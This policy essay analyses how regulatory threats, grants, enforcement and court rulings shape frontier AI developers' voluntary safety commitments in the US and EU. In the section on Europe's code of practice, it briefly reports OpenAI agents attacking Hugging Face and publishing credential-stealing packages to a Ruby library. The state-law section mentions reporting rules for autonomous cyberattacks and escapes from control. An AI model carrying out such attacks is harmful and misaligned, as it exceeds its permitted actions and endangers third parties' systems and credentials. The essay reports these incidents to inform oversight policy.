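| 60% | $240 million | $290 million |

In the working-paper version, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli show that a regulator and a single company can always find an agreement that suits both. Fleckinger and Glachant explain that this is because each further cut in pollution costs the company more and does the public less good, so both sides prefer a certain, moderate cut to a large cut if a law passes and none if it doesn't. Officials also save the effort of getting a bill passed. The agreement is generally more demanding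 when a law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can reach the level that is best for society, but this is not guaranteed.

Companies can lobby to make a law less likely. In the example with a subsidy, cutting the chance of a law from 30% to 5% reduces the largest demand a developer would accept by $100 million. A developer facing a demand at that limit would therefore gain from any lobbying campaign that achieved this cut for less than $100 million. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models a lobbying contest between an industry group and an environmental group. In the model, an agreement still emerges, and it is better for society than the threatened pollution quota. But AI companies can outspend the groups that want them regulated, so the threat of regulation behind an AI agreement may be weak.

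A developer may also accept a deal and then only pretend to comply. Suppose officials have a 25% chance of catching a developer that cheats, which would then lose the $50 million subsidy and again face a 30% chance of a law. Its expected loss from cheating is $42.5 million, so it will honestly carry out only demands that cost less than that. It would still sign a deal that demanded $170 million of work. If the scandal of being caught raised the chance of a law to 90%, the expected loss would rise to $102.5 million. Officials could achieve almost the same result by raising their chance of catching cheating to 60%, even if a scandal didn't make a law more likely.

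### Where the bargain lands

The formula gives the most that officials can ask for, but they may settle for much less. Suppose the $400 million law would prevent $800 million of harm, and that quadrupling a developer's safety spending doubles the harm it prevents. A 30% chance of the law is then worth $120 million to society after costs. A voluntary deal in which the developer spends only about $11 million is worth the same, because the first precautions prevent the most harm per dollar. Leaving the subsidy aside, both sides would therefore prefer any deal between $11 million and $120 million to a 30% chance of the law.

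Where they end up in that range depends on bargaining power. At the top, society gains about $318 million, nearly three times as much as at the bottom. Officials who need an announcement before a summit, or who cannot check a developer's claims about its costs, will probably end up near the bottom. They do better if they can wait and the developer cannot.

A weak deal can also block a better law. Suppose officials promise not to legislate in exchange for $15 million of safety work, worth about $140 million to society after costs. Then an accident happens. Without the promise, it would have raised the law's chance of passing to 80%, and that chance would be worth $320 million. An agreement that expires after two years, or reopens after a serious incident, would limit this loss. But the developer does the safety work in exchange for protection from the law, so it will do less if officials can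 easily withdraw that protection.

Developers can also act before negotiations start. In the example, a developer that voluntarily spends $25 million reduces what the law would add from $400 million to $225 million. If officials push for a law in proportion to what it would add, its chance of passing falls from 30% to about 17%. The largest deal officials can then get, including the $25 million already spent, falls from $120 million to about $88 million. Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that self-regulation leaves society worse off when officials then negotiate an agreement, but better off when they can only legislate.

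That result disappears if officials can influence how strict the law is but not whether it passes, and an earlier model by Lyon and Maxwell, with a different order of events, reached the opposite conclusion. AI developers' safety frameworks also depart from the model, because companies wrote them voluntarily and so gave California something ready-made to turn into a legal duty. Self-regulation can therefore make a law easier to pass as well as less urgent.

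### When one threat covers a whole industry

A threat against an entire industry gives each company a reason to let the others make the required changes. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates this with two identical companies that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16 and will tax both companies $4 a unit if they miss the target. The table shows what one company earns depending on what its rival does.

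| | Rival joins the agreement | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Company joins | $96 | $84 |
| Company stays out | $100 | $64 |

If its rival joins, a company earns more by staying out. If its rival stays out, the company earns more by making the whole cut alone than by paying the tax. One company therefore joins while the other stays out. They meet the target, but at twice the necessary cost, because the company that joins has to make expensive cuts while the other makes none. With a stricter target of 12 units, a company that joins alone earns no more than it would under the tax, so both may stay out, causing the agreement to fail.

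Free-riding would do more damage in AI than in pollution control, because one company's extra pollution cuts can make up for another's emissions, but careful testing by one developer does not make a rival's untested model any safer. The government can address this by directing the threat at whichever company stays out. In the example, if each company had to cut only its own share and only a company that refused paid the tax, a company would earn $96 by joining and $64 by refusing, whatever its rival did.

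### The enforcement pyramid

A regulator whose only sanction is very severe will seldom use it, and companies know that. Shutting down a frontier developer for filing a report late would be absurd. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, propose an enforcement pyramid, in which officials start at the base with persuasion, which they use most often, and move up to harsher measures if a company keeps refusing to comply. An AI regulator might first ask a developer to explain a missed test, then publish a finding, order a repair by a fixed date, impose a fine and finally suspend the model.

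The idea draws on tit-for-tat, a strategy that the political scientist John Scholz applied to regulation. Officials cooperate until a company cheats, punish it promptly, and forgive it when it complies again. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that persuasion alone fails with companies that care only about profit, while frequent punishment alienates those that want to behave well and uses up money that could pay for inspections. They think regulators can rely more on persuasion when they have a wider range of sanctions available.

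Their argument also covers motives the formula leaves out. Executives whose companies had been through scandals told Braithwaite and a colleague that they cared deeply about their reputations, even where profits had not suffered. Nursing homes often agreed to costly improvements in places where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. AI developers employ many people who worry about the effects of their work, so respectful requests may work better, and crude threats worse, than pM + S predicts.

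Moving down the pyramid is as important as moving up. Valerie Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (2007) describes officials who explain their disapproval, escalate if the other side makes no genuine effort, and ease off once it cooperates. In June 2026 the Commerce Department eased its controls on Anthropic in stages, but it had started near the top of the pyramid because export law gave it no simple way to order a repair.

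John Braithwaite's summary of responsive regulation lists studies of tax, corporate crime and company disclosure as evidence that the method works. In these fields, officials deal with many companies, often repeatedly, and usually risk little by being lenient the first time. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and a first failure could be catastrophic. An AI regulator may therefore have to start with measures stronger than persuasion for the most dangerous capabilities, and keep persuasion for matters such as late paperwork.

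### What makes a threat believable

Political scientists call the influence of possible state action the "shadow of hierarchy". Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied European environmental policy and found that the threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves. But a believable threat may not be enough. Niclas Meyer examined intermodal transport, in which goods travel by more than one means, such as ship and rail. The European Commission's threat to legislate was very credible and public bodies had considerable control over the process, yet the industry did not produce the expected result. A threat gives companies a reason to agree, but they still have to settle who will bear the costs.

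A threat is more likely to work if it has five things behind it:

- **Legal authority.** Officials hold the power already, or a legislature could realistically grant it.
- **Capacity.** They have the staff and technical skill to notice a refusal and act on it.
- **Political will.** Leaders would accept the cost of acting, including complaints from a powerful industry.
- **A stated trigger.** Developers know which act or omission would bring the power into use.
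- **A promise to hold back.** A developer that complies can expect better treatment than one that refuses.

Officials who concentrate on the threat of regulation can neglect what they promise companies. Innes and Sam (2008) compare two US Environmental Protection Agency programmes that made different promises. In the earlier one, the agency told companies that joining would bring no relief from normal enforcement and that declining would bring no extra scrutiny. In the later one, Performance Track, it offered members less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. The American review of frontier models, like Performance Track, rewards developers that join, but it lacks the earlier programme's protection for those that decline.

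### Europe's code of practice

The European Union has the clearest version of this arrangement. Its AI Act has imposed duties on makers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them.

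A company that signs the code can use it to demonstrate compliance. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Commission has indicated that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code and will give them "increased trust". If signing cut a developer's chance of a $1 billion fine from 6% to 1%, it would reduce the developer's expected fines by $50 million. But neither the code nor the Commission's guidelines bind a court, so a judge could still read the law differently.

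Meta declined to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies still have to obey the law, so refusing the code does not let them free-ride in the way Dawson and Segerson describe. They have only given up an easier way to show that they comply.

The main weakness is the trigger for reporting accidents. Developers must report a "serious incident", a term legislators defined for complete AI systems before they added rules for the underlying models. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI notes that "property" appears to mean physical objects, which would exclude many cyberattacks. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity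 breaches, but a court might not agree. The duties may also not apply to a model that a developer uses only internally.

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but not about an incident in May, when its agents flooded a public library of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The July attack came only weeks before the power to fine was due to take effect, which may have encouraged OpenAI to report it. But that attack was also far more prominent, so it is unclear from these two cases how much the prospect of fines mattered.

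LawAI's account of how the Commission handles these incidents describes guidelines and reports but no penalty. LawAI suggests that the Commission state clearly which incidents count and treat developers that report everything as acting in good faith. Under the code, a report is already not an admission of wrongdoing. A stronger provision would also protect the reporter from sanctions, as aviation does. These changes would fix the two weakest parts of the European threat, the trigger and the promise, without a new law.

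### Washington's voluntary commitments

The threat of federal regulation in the United States has changed with each administration. On 21 July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Crowell & Moring's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* (2023) names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and lists security testing before release among the commitments. Three months later President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report to the government, which made further regulation look likely. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

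The companies' promises therefore outlasted most of the threat behind them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises the 2023 commitments because officials and executives negotiated them without public debate or authority from Congress. It adds that laboratories revise their commitments unilaterally. (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined how far the companies had kept their word.)

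Anthropic's pause pledge shows how easily a developer can withdraw a promise. The company had said it would stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that pledge with a policy of pausing only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). California's SB 53, which was already in force, can penalize large developers for not following their published frameworks. But it allows a developer to drop a commitment from its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

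It is hard to know whether a stronger federal threat would have saved the pledge. If keeping the pledge made a milder law more likely, a 30% chance of a law that made every developer pause would have given Anthropic some reason to keep it. Competition would still have given Anthropic a reason to drop it, because a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals immediately, while a law might take years to pass.

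The administration weakened its own position further in June 2026. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) describes that month's order as "light-touch", and GRC Report's *White House Unveils AI Security Framework Built on Industry Cooperation* lists the absence of a licensing requirement among its main points. A developer reading the order would have thought a mandate less likely, but the export controls on Anthropic ten days later would have made a sudden shutdown seem more likely.

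In September 2026 leading developers and the White House agreed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which appears to be the text of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, each company must do four things:

1. Set up "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and how they behave.
2. Give an internal team the power to put those controls into practice.
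3. Hire an outside auditor to check the first two.
4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

Cato welcomes the flexibility and points out a possible means of enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, so it might bring a case against a company that publicly promised an audit and did not carry one out. That would give the commitment more force than the promises of 2023 appeared to have. But a developer that doesn't sign makes no promise for the FTC to enforce, so the threat misses the companies it most needs to reach. The commitment's vague wording also weakens the threat, because a company can claim that almost any system of controls is "robust".

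Cato asks what would happen to a new laboratory that ignored the agreement, whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and whether the penalty for a breach would be a fine or something like the June export controls. The commitment leaves these questions open. The five conditions are only partly met. Officials have some legal authority and have shown that they will use it, but they have not said what would trigger its use or promised to hold back.

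The administration may still fill some of these gaps. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said on 12 October that the government would not "just sit around and wait" for companies to report on their own work, according to MeriTalk. He suggested that auditors report to company boards while officials remain able to check compliance and bring cases under existing law. He also opposed slowing AI development broadly, which makes a threat to halt the whole industry less believable than a threat to sue one company.

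A government's stated dislike of regulation does not reliably predict later policy, though. Ayres and Braithwaite recall that in 1982 the Reagan administration paid for 1,800 state health-facility inspectors, down from 2,400. By the time Reagan left office, the number had risen above 4,000. Savings-bank failures in the same decade led to tighter financial supervision. An AI developer planning several years ahead has to consider how an accident or a new Congress could change policy, as well as the current president's position.

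### State laws and efforts to override them

State laws preserve some of the threat of direct regulation when the federal government withdraws it. In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 and asked experts for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which included more disclosure, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and incident reports. SB 53, a less strict law than SB 1047 would have been, followed in September 2025. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices while the state gathers evidence for later laws. This evidence strengthens the threat because legislators who know what is going wrong can write a stricter law more quickly.

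The law's direct penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, which is small for the largest companies. The reporting duty also has gaps. As LawAI explains, a developer must report stolen weights or loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It only has to give a short description of an incident, and the law does not let the state's emergency office demand a technical investigation.

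California has begun to respond with an executive order, N-9-26, that directed officials to recommend amendments, including a definition that would cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. LawAI proposes that developers report the theft of weights, autonomous cyberattacks and escapes from control whether or not anyone is hurt. It also proposes that the emergency office get powers to investigate and to add new categories by regulation. The state began with disclosure, found that it was missing serious events, and is now considering stronger powers, which is close to how a pyramid should work.

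New York and Illinois have followed California's example. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California's SB 53 normally allows 15 days. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois legislators went further with SB 315, which requires yearly outside audits. A developer that persuades one state to be lenient still has to deal with the others.

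These states add to the threat. Suppose each of the three has a 10% chance of passing a much stricter law, and a developer would apply one state's rules to its whole American business. If the states decide independently, there is about a 27% chance that at least one will act. If such a law would cost the developer $400 million, it would have reason to accept voluntary requirements costing up to about $108 million, before any subsidy. That limit falls to about $54 million if developers also expect a 50% chance that Congress will override such laws. States often copy one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and the chance that at least one will act is probably lower than 27%.

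Congress could pre-empt state laws, replacing them with a federal law on the same subject. In 2025 the House voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Some developers have kept asking for a single set of rules. This also gives the states some influence over federal policy, because a company facing three different reporting systems has more reason to accept a demanding federal law that replaces them.

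Federal pre-emption need not lower standards. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model as critical safety incidents, even without the injury that California's SB 53 requires. If that definition replaced California's, officials would hear about more incidents. But if the federal law also barred states from adding duties, states could not respond when developers found a way round it, and the threat of stricter state laws would disappear. A federal minimum that states may exceed would keep that threat.

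The president has also tried to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and, as far as the law allows, to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. That money is what remains in a $42 billion programme after states have paid for new connections. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants.

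The order cannot repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but it can make further state laws less likely. A governor deciding whether to sign an audit requirement has to weigh it against losing broadband money, which voters will notice, even if a court might later rule the condition unlawful. The effect would be hard to see, because a legislator who drops a clause to protect a grant leaves no veto or court case behind. Large states with other sources of revenue can resist more easily than poor ones, so the condition is less likely to deter California than to deter smaller states from copying it.

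## Legal limits on conditions and threats

An American official needs a statute that permits a grant term, order or threat, and even then the Constitution limits what the official may demand and how. A state that lost broadband money over its AI law could argue in court that the government had no right to impose that condition. Developers can challenge such measures on similar grounds.

### Does a statute permit it?

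An executive order can tell an agency how to use its powers but cannot give it new ones. The June 2026 letter that took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline therefore had to rely on existing law. It cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Officials may do this by telling a single company that it needs a licence. But the section covers technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. An official who relies on the section should check that this process covered the model in question.

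The other was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets officials require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence in listed countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for that concern. However, the letter covered foreigners everywhere, so people in unlisted countries such as Canada also lost access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

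Both provisions also depend on whether using a model remotely counts as an export. Customers abroad sent requests to Anthropic's computers and got answers back, but never received Fable 5 itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of software was not an export if the user did not receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not cover it. Together, the opinions and the bill make the government's position hard to defend, although legislators sometimes pass a law just to settle a doubt.

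The government could argue that access to a model can amount to handing over the technology, because a rival could train its own model on a large number of answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software. If a company in the United States gives a foreigner controlled source code, the regulations treat that as an export to the person's home country. They exempt object code, the version a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. By the same reasoning, access to a model probably should not count as an export just because distillation is possible.

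Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. That theory would support banning particular answers better than banning a whole model. Export law applies most clearly to the model's weights, but Anthropic's customers never had those, so a control on weights would have affected only the company's foreign employees.

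Officials who want a firmer basis could publish a control that applies to every model above a stated technical threshold. Mayer Brown points to an existing export category they could use for newly controlled items. Publishing the control would also inform other developers of the government's concerns.

### Could a court stop it?

The government can keep a model offline even on a doubtful legal theory, because courts have little power to review export decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act usually lets companies ask a judge to set aside an unreasonable agency decision, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most export decisions from that review. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers. The Supreme Court warned in 2025 that the second argument rarely succeeds when Congress has closed off ordinary review.

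Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued 11 days after the June letter, so the Cato Institute goes too far in arguing that a company cannot turn to the courts at all if the government keeps its reasons secret. Legion, an American company with developers in Canada, had used Fable 5 to build and run its legal software. It argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and that no export classification covered access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

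The government lifted the controls a week after Legion filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. Legion then dropped the case, as its lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court did not rule on whether the letter was lawful.

Anthropic negotiated over the letter instead of suing. The law firm HSF Kramer suggests that negotiation may get a company a faster and better result than litigation. Negotiating was sensible for a company losing sales every day, but it left the Commerce Department free to try the same legal theory on another developer.

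### Does the condition reach beyond the programme?

A government may decide what its money pays for, but under the unconstitutional-conditions doctrine it may not require people to give up a constitutional right as a condition of receiving a benefit. The doctrine applies even if nobody was entitled to the benefit.

The leading case on grants is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress had funded work against HIV and AIDS abroad and barred groups from using the money to promote prostitution. It also required most groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Some groups feared the policy would alienate the people they were trying to help and limit what they could say in privately funded work. The Supreme Court struck down the policy requirement, six to two. It held that Congress could define the programme but could not use the money to control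 speech outside it. The justices admitted that the line between the two is not always clear.

An agency that gives an AI developer a grant could require it to report the results of tests the grant paid for. The agency could probably also require the same tests on models it did not fund, because testing is mainly conduct rather than speech, and the research guidelines that NIH attaches to its grants already cover research NIH did not fund. But it could not require the developer to endorse federal licensing of AI or stop criticising the agency. It is less clear whether the agency could make the developer publish its opinion of the risks of all its models, so requiring a confidential report to the agency would be legally safer.

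The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) used this doctrine to support Anthropic against the Pentagon. The argument is weak against the demand for a model usable for any lawful purpose, because that demand described what the Pentagon wanted to buy. The argument is stronger against an order requiring contractors to stop all other business with Anthropic.

Grants to states follow different rules. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol, but said that such conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the money. In 2012 it ruled that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's existing money for Medicaid, the health care programme for people on low incomes, if the state refused to expand it, because that left states no real choice. The president's broadband condition is open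 to challenge because Congress did not write it and AI safety has little to do with broadband. A state would find it harder to show that it had no choice, since the order puts at risk only the money left after the state has paid for new connections.

### Is the pressure coercion?

Officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it, but they may not use threats to suppress speech that they could not ban directly. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission had no power to ban the publications, but its letters thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited distributors to ask what they had done in response. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Supreme Court held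 that the commission's conduct was unconstitutional censorship.

The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association claimed that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this would violate the First Amendment if true. Courts ask whether a reasonable person would see the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. An appeals court later held that Vullo could not be sued for damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted, so a company that was coerced may still receive no compensation.

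The table applies the four factors that courts often use to the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409.

| Factor | Evidence of a threat | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The official's words and tone | Emil Michael said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not cooperate | The order calls the review voluntary and rules out a mandatory licence |
| Power over the company | The Commerce Department can send a letter that takes effect immediately | The department's power over remote access is doubtful |
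| How the company took it | OpenAI limited a launch at the government's request two weeks after the June letter | OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree |
| Mention of consequences | Michael named a penalty | The order sets no penalty for declining |

A court could reasonably find a threat here, mostly because of Michael's remarks, which the Cato Institute also thinks could amount to jawboning. But the developer would have to show that officials were trying to suppress speech. The violation would be obvious if officials threatened export controls unless a model gave kinder answers about the president. But if they wanted 30 days to test whether the model could attack a power grid, the developer would first have to persuade the court that releasing a model is speech.

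An official can reduce the legal risk by promising in writing that refusing a review will not count against the developer, and by keeping the staff who request reviews out of export decisions. The government could still act on separate evidence that a model was dangerous.

### What courts decided about the Pentagon's ban

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the labels in two courts. It won in California in August 2026 and lost in Washington in September.

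Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic without a trial in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) because the important facts were not in dispute. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them. The Pentagon's memo said that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A few days before the ban, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude under a law meant for products essential to national security. Lin thought this threat was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

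The evidence of motive mattered because refusing to supply something is not necessarily speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that punishing a company for refusing to take part in something it considers wrong does not automatically violate the First Amendment. But the president had called Anthropic "woke" and Hegseth had attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric", which suggested that they objected to its views as well as its refusal.

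Lin also distinguished between the government acting as a customer and acting as a sovereign. As a customer, it has more freedom to drop a supplier over the supplier's speech. But Hegseth had told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to the military. No customer could do that, so Lin applied the stricter test that protects the general public, though she said Anthropic would have won under either test. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

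In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result by two votes to one, under a more broadly worded statute. The table compares the rulings, with some of the reasoning taken from National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

| Issue | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | Section 3252 of title 10, which covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Section 4713 of title 41, which covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product |
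| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes | No, and training limits into Claude counts as manipulation |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | Anthropic criticised it in public | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, officials should have given notice first | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Permanent injunction for Anthropic | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain stands |

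The D.C. Circuit pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's campaigning for years and acted only when contract talks failed. That is a good explanation for why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not for why contractors should have to end unrelated business with Anthropic, a ban at issue only in the California case. The rulings therefore conflict on motive, but an official can draw the same lesson from both, which is to limit any sanction to the government's own purchases and contracts.

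The September ruling could also penalise developers for safety measures. National Law Review warns that the ruling's reasoning could apply to any software supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying. If a developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, perhaps because a grant requires it, the Pentagon could have grounds to exclude that developer. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson said that a contractor would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

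On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says that such requests usually fail, but that the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improve Anthropic's chances. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal the California ruling. For now, the D.C. Circuit loss matters more to contractors, because one valid designation is enough to keep Claude out of Pentagon work.

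### Is releasing a model protected speech?

If releasing a model counts as speech, an approval gate is much harder to defend, because American courts are very suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. The best precedent for developers is a case from the 1990s, in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish encryption software online. A panel of appeals judges held in 1999 that source code was speech and the rule was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, which ended without another ruling on the point, but a different appeals court agreed in 2000 that source code is protected speech.

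Supporters of this argument say that model weights are information too, and that a developer shapes a model's answers much as an editor shapes a newspaper. The Cato Institute adds that a president with an undefined power over dangerous models could use it against a model he considered too "woke".

The usual reply is that nobody reads billions of weights to learn from them, as people do with source code. Computers run the weights to perform tasks, which might include breaking into another computer. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still allowed a ban on posting it online because of what the program did. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. Judge Lin did not need to decide Anthropic's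 claims that officials had discriminated against its viewpoint.

The reply is convincing for a rule about cyberattacks or biological weapons, which concerns what a model can do, but not for a rule about a model's political opinions. Developers of open-weight models have a stronger claim than developers that only sell access, because the government would be stopping them from publishing their models.

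A well-designed approval gate might survive even if courts treated a model's release as speech. In 1965, when American states still censored films, the Supreme Court ruled that a censor had to go to court quickly and prove that the film was unprotected speech. A gate would have the best chance if it covered a short list of dangerous abilities, had a strict deadline and required officials to justify any longer delay to a judge. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaves suspension to a federal judge, comes closest to this design.

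### How the European Union differs

European Union law gives developers more protection against formal orders. A measure must be proportionate, going no further than its purpose requires, and officials must state their reasons. A company normally has a right to be heard before the European Commission decides against it, and it can ask the EU's courts to annul the decision. Under the AI Act, the Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine the Commission imposes under the Act.

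If the Commission had ordered Fable 5 off the European market, it would have had to explain why blocking the reported technique was not enough. Judges could then have reviewed that explanation and the Commission's legal authority. But a case can take years, and the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. EU judges also tend to defer to the Commission on technical questions. National security remains mainly a matter for member states.

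The EU offers less protection against informal pressure than the US does. Its courts can annul only acts that have legal effects, so a company that delayed a model after a worrying phone call from a Commission official might have nothing to challenge. An American company could try to bring a claim under *Vullo* if it could show that the official was targeting its speech.

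## Judging whether developers changed their practices

A lawful incentive still wastes money if it rewards developers for what they would have done anyway. Additionality is the part of a change that would not have happened without the incentive. Evaluators cannot observe it directly, because they never see what a developer that took a grant would have done without one. They have to estimate it by comparing that developer with others, or with itself at other times.

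It is harder to judge whether a voluntary scheme changed developers' practices, because companies choose whether to join. A developer that already lets outsiders test its models can promise more access with little extra work, so it is more likely to sign up than one that would have to start from nothing. Members may then have better practices than non-members on the day the scheme begins. This selection bias can also make members look worse than non-members, when companies with poor records join to improve their image.

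### What a before-and-after figure hides

Suppose several developers accept the $10 million grant described earlier, which requires 20 working days of outside access before a release. The table shows average days of access per release.

| | Before the grant | After the grant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that took the grant | 14 | 20 | +6 |
| Developers that did not | 5 | 9 | +4 |

The grant probably added only two days of testing. Grantees added six days, but developers without a grant also added four, perhaps because customers had started asking for more testing. Comparing the two groups only after the grant would suggest an effect of 11 days. If the effect was two days, each extra day cost $5 million, not the $1.7 million implied by the grantees' six-day increase.

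This method, known as difference in differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the grant. If the grantees were already planning a faster expansion, the true effect is smaller than two days and could be zero. If the other developers added days only to keep up with the grantees, the true effect is larger than two days.

A target can also be lower than what the existing trend would deliver. German industry pledged to cut its energy use by 20% by 2005. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2007) note in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs* that this came to 1.3% a year, less than the 2.3% a year by which the industry had cut its emissions between 1970 and 1993.

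### The long argument over 33/50

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched 33/50, a voluntary programme that economists have studied especially closely. Innes and Sam examined its effects on pollution and on government enforcement. The programme aimed to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The EPA wrote to the heads of about 8,000 companies, and roughly 1,300 joined. These companies got publicity and certificates, had no individual targets, and faced no penalty for dropping out. The EPA announced that it had reached the 50% goal a year early.

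*Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), was less favourable. Companies had reported cuts of 595 million pounds by 1992, but the auditors found that about 40% came before the programme started and about 26% came from companies that never joined. Those shares may overlap, so members made roughly 200 to 360 million pounds of the cuts after the launch. Some of that would probably have happened anyway, since companies also reported substantial cuts in chemicals that the programme did not target.

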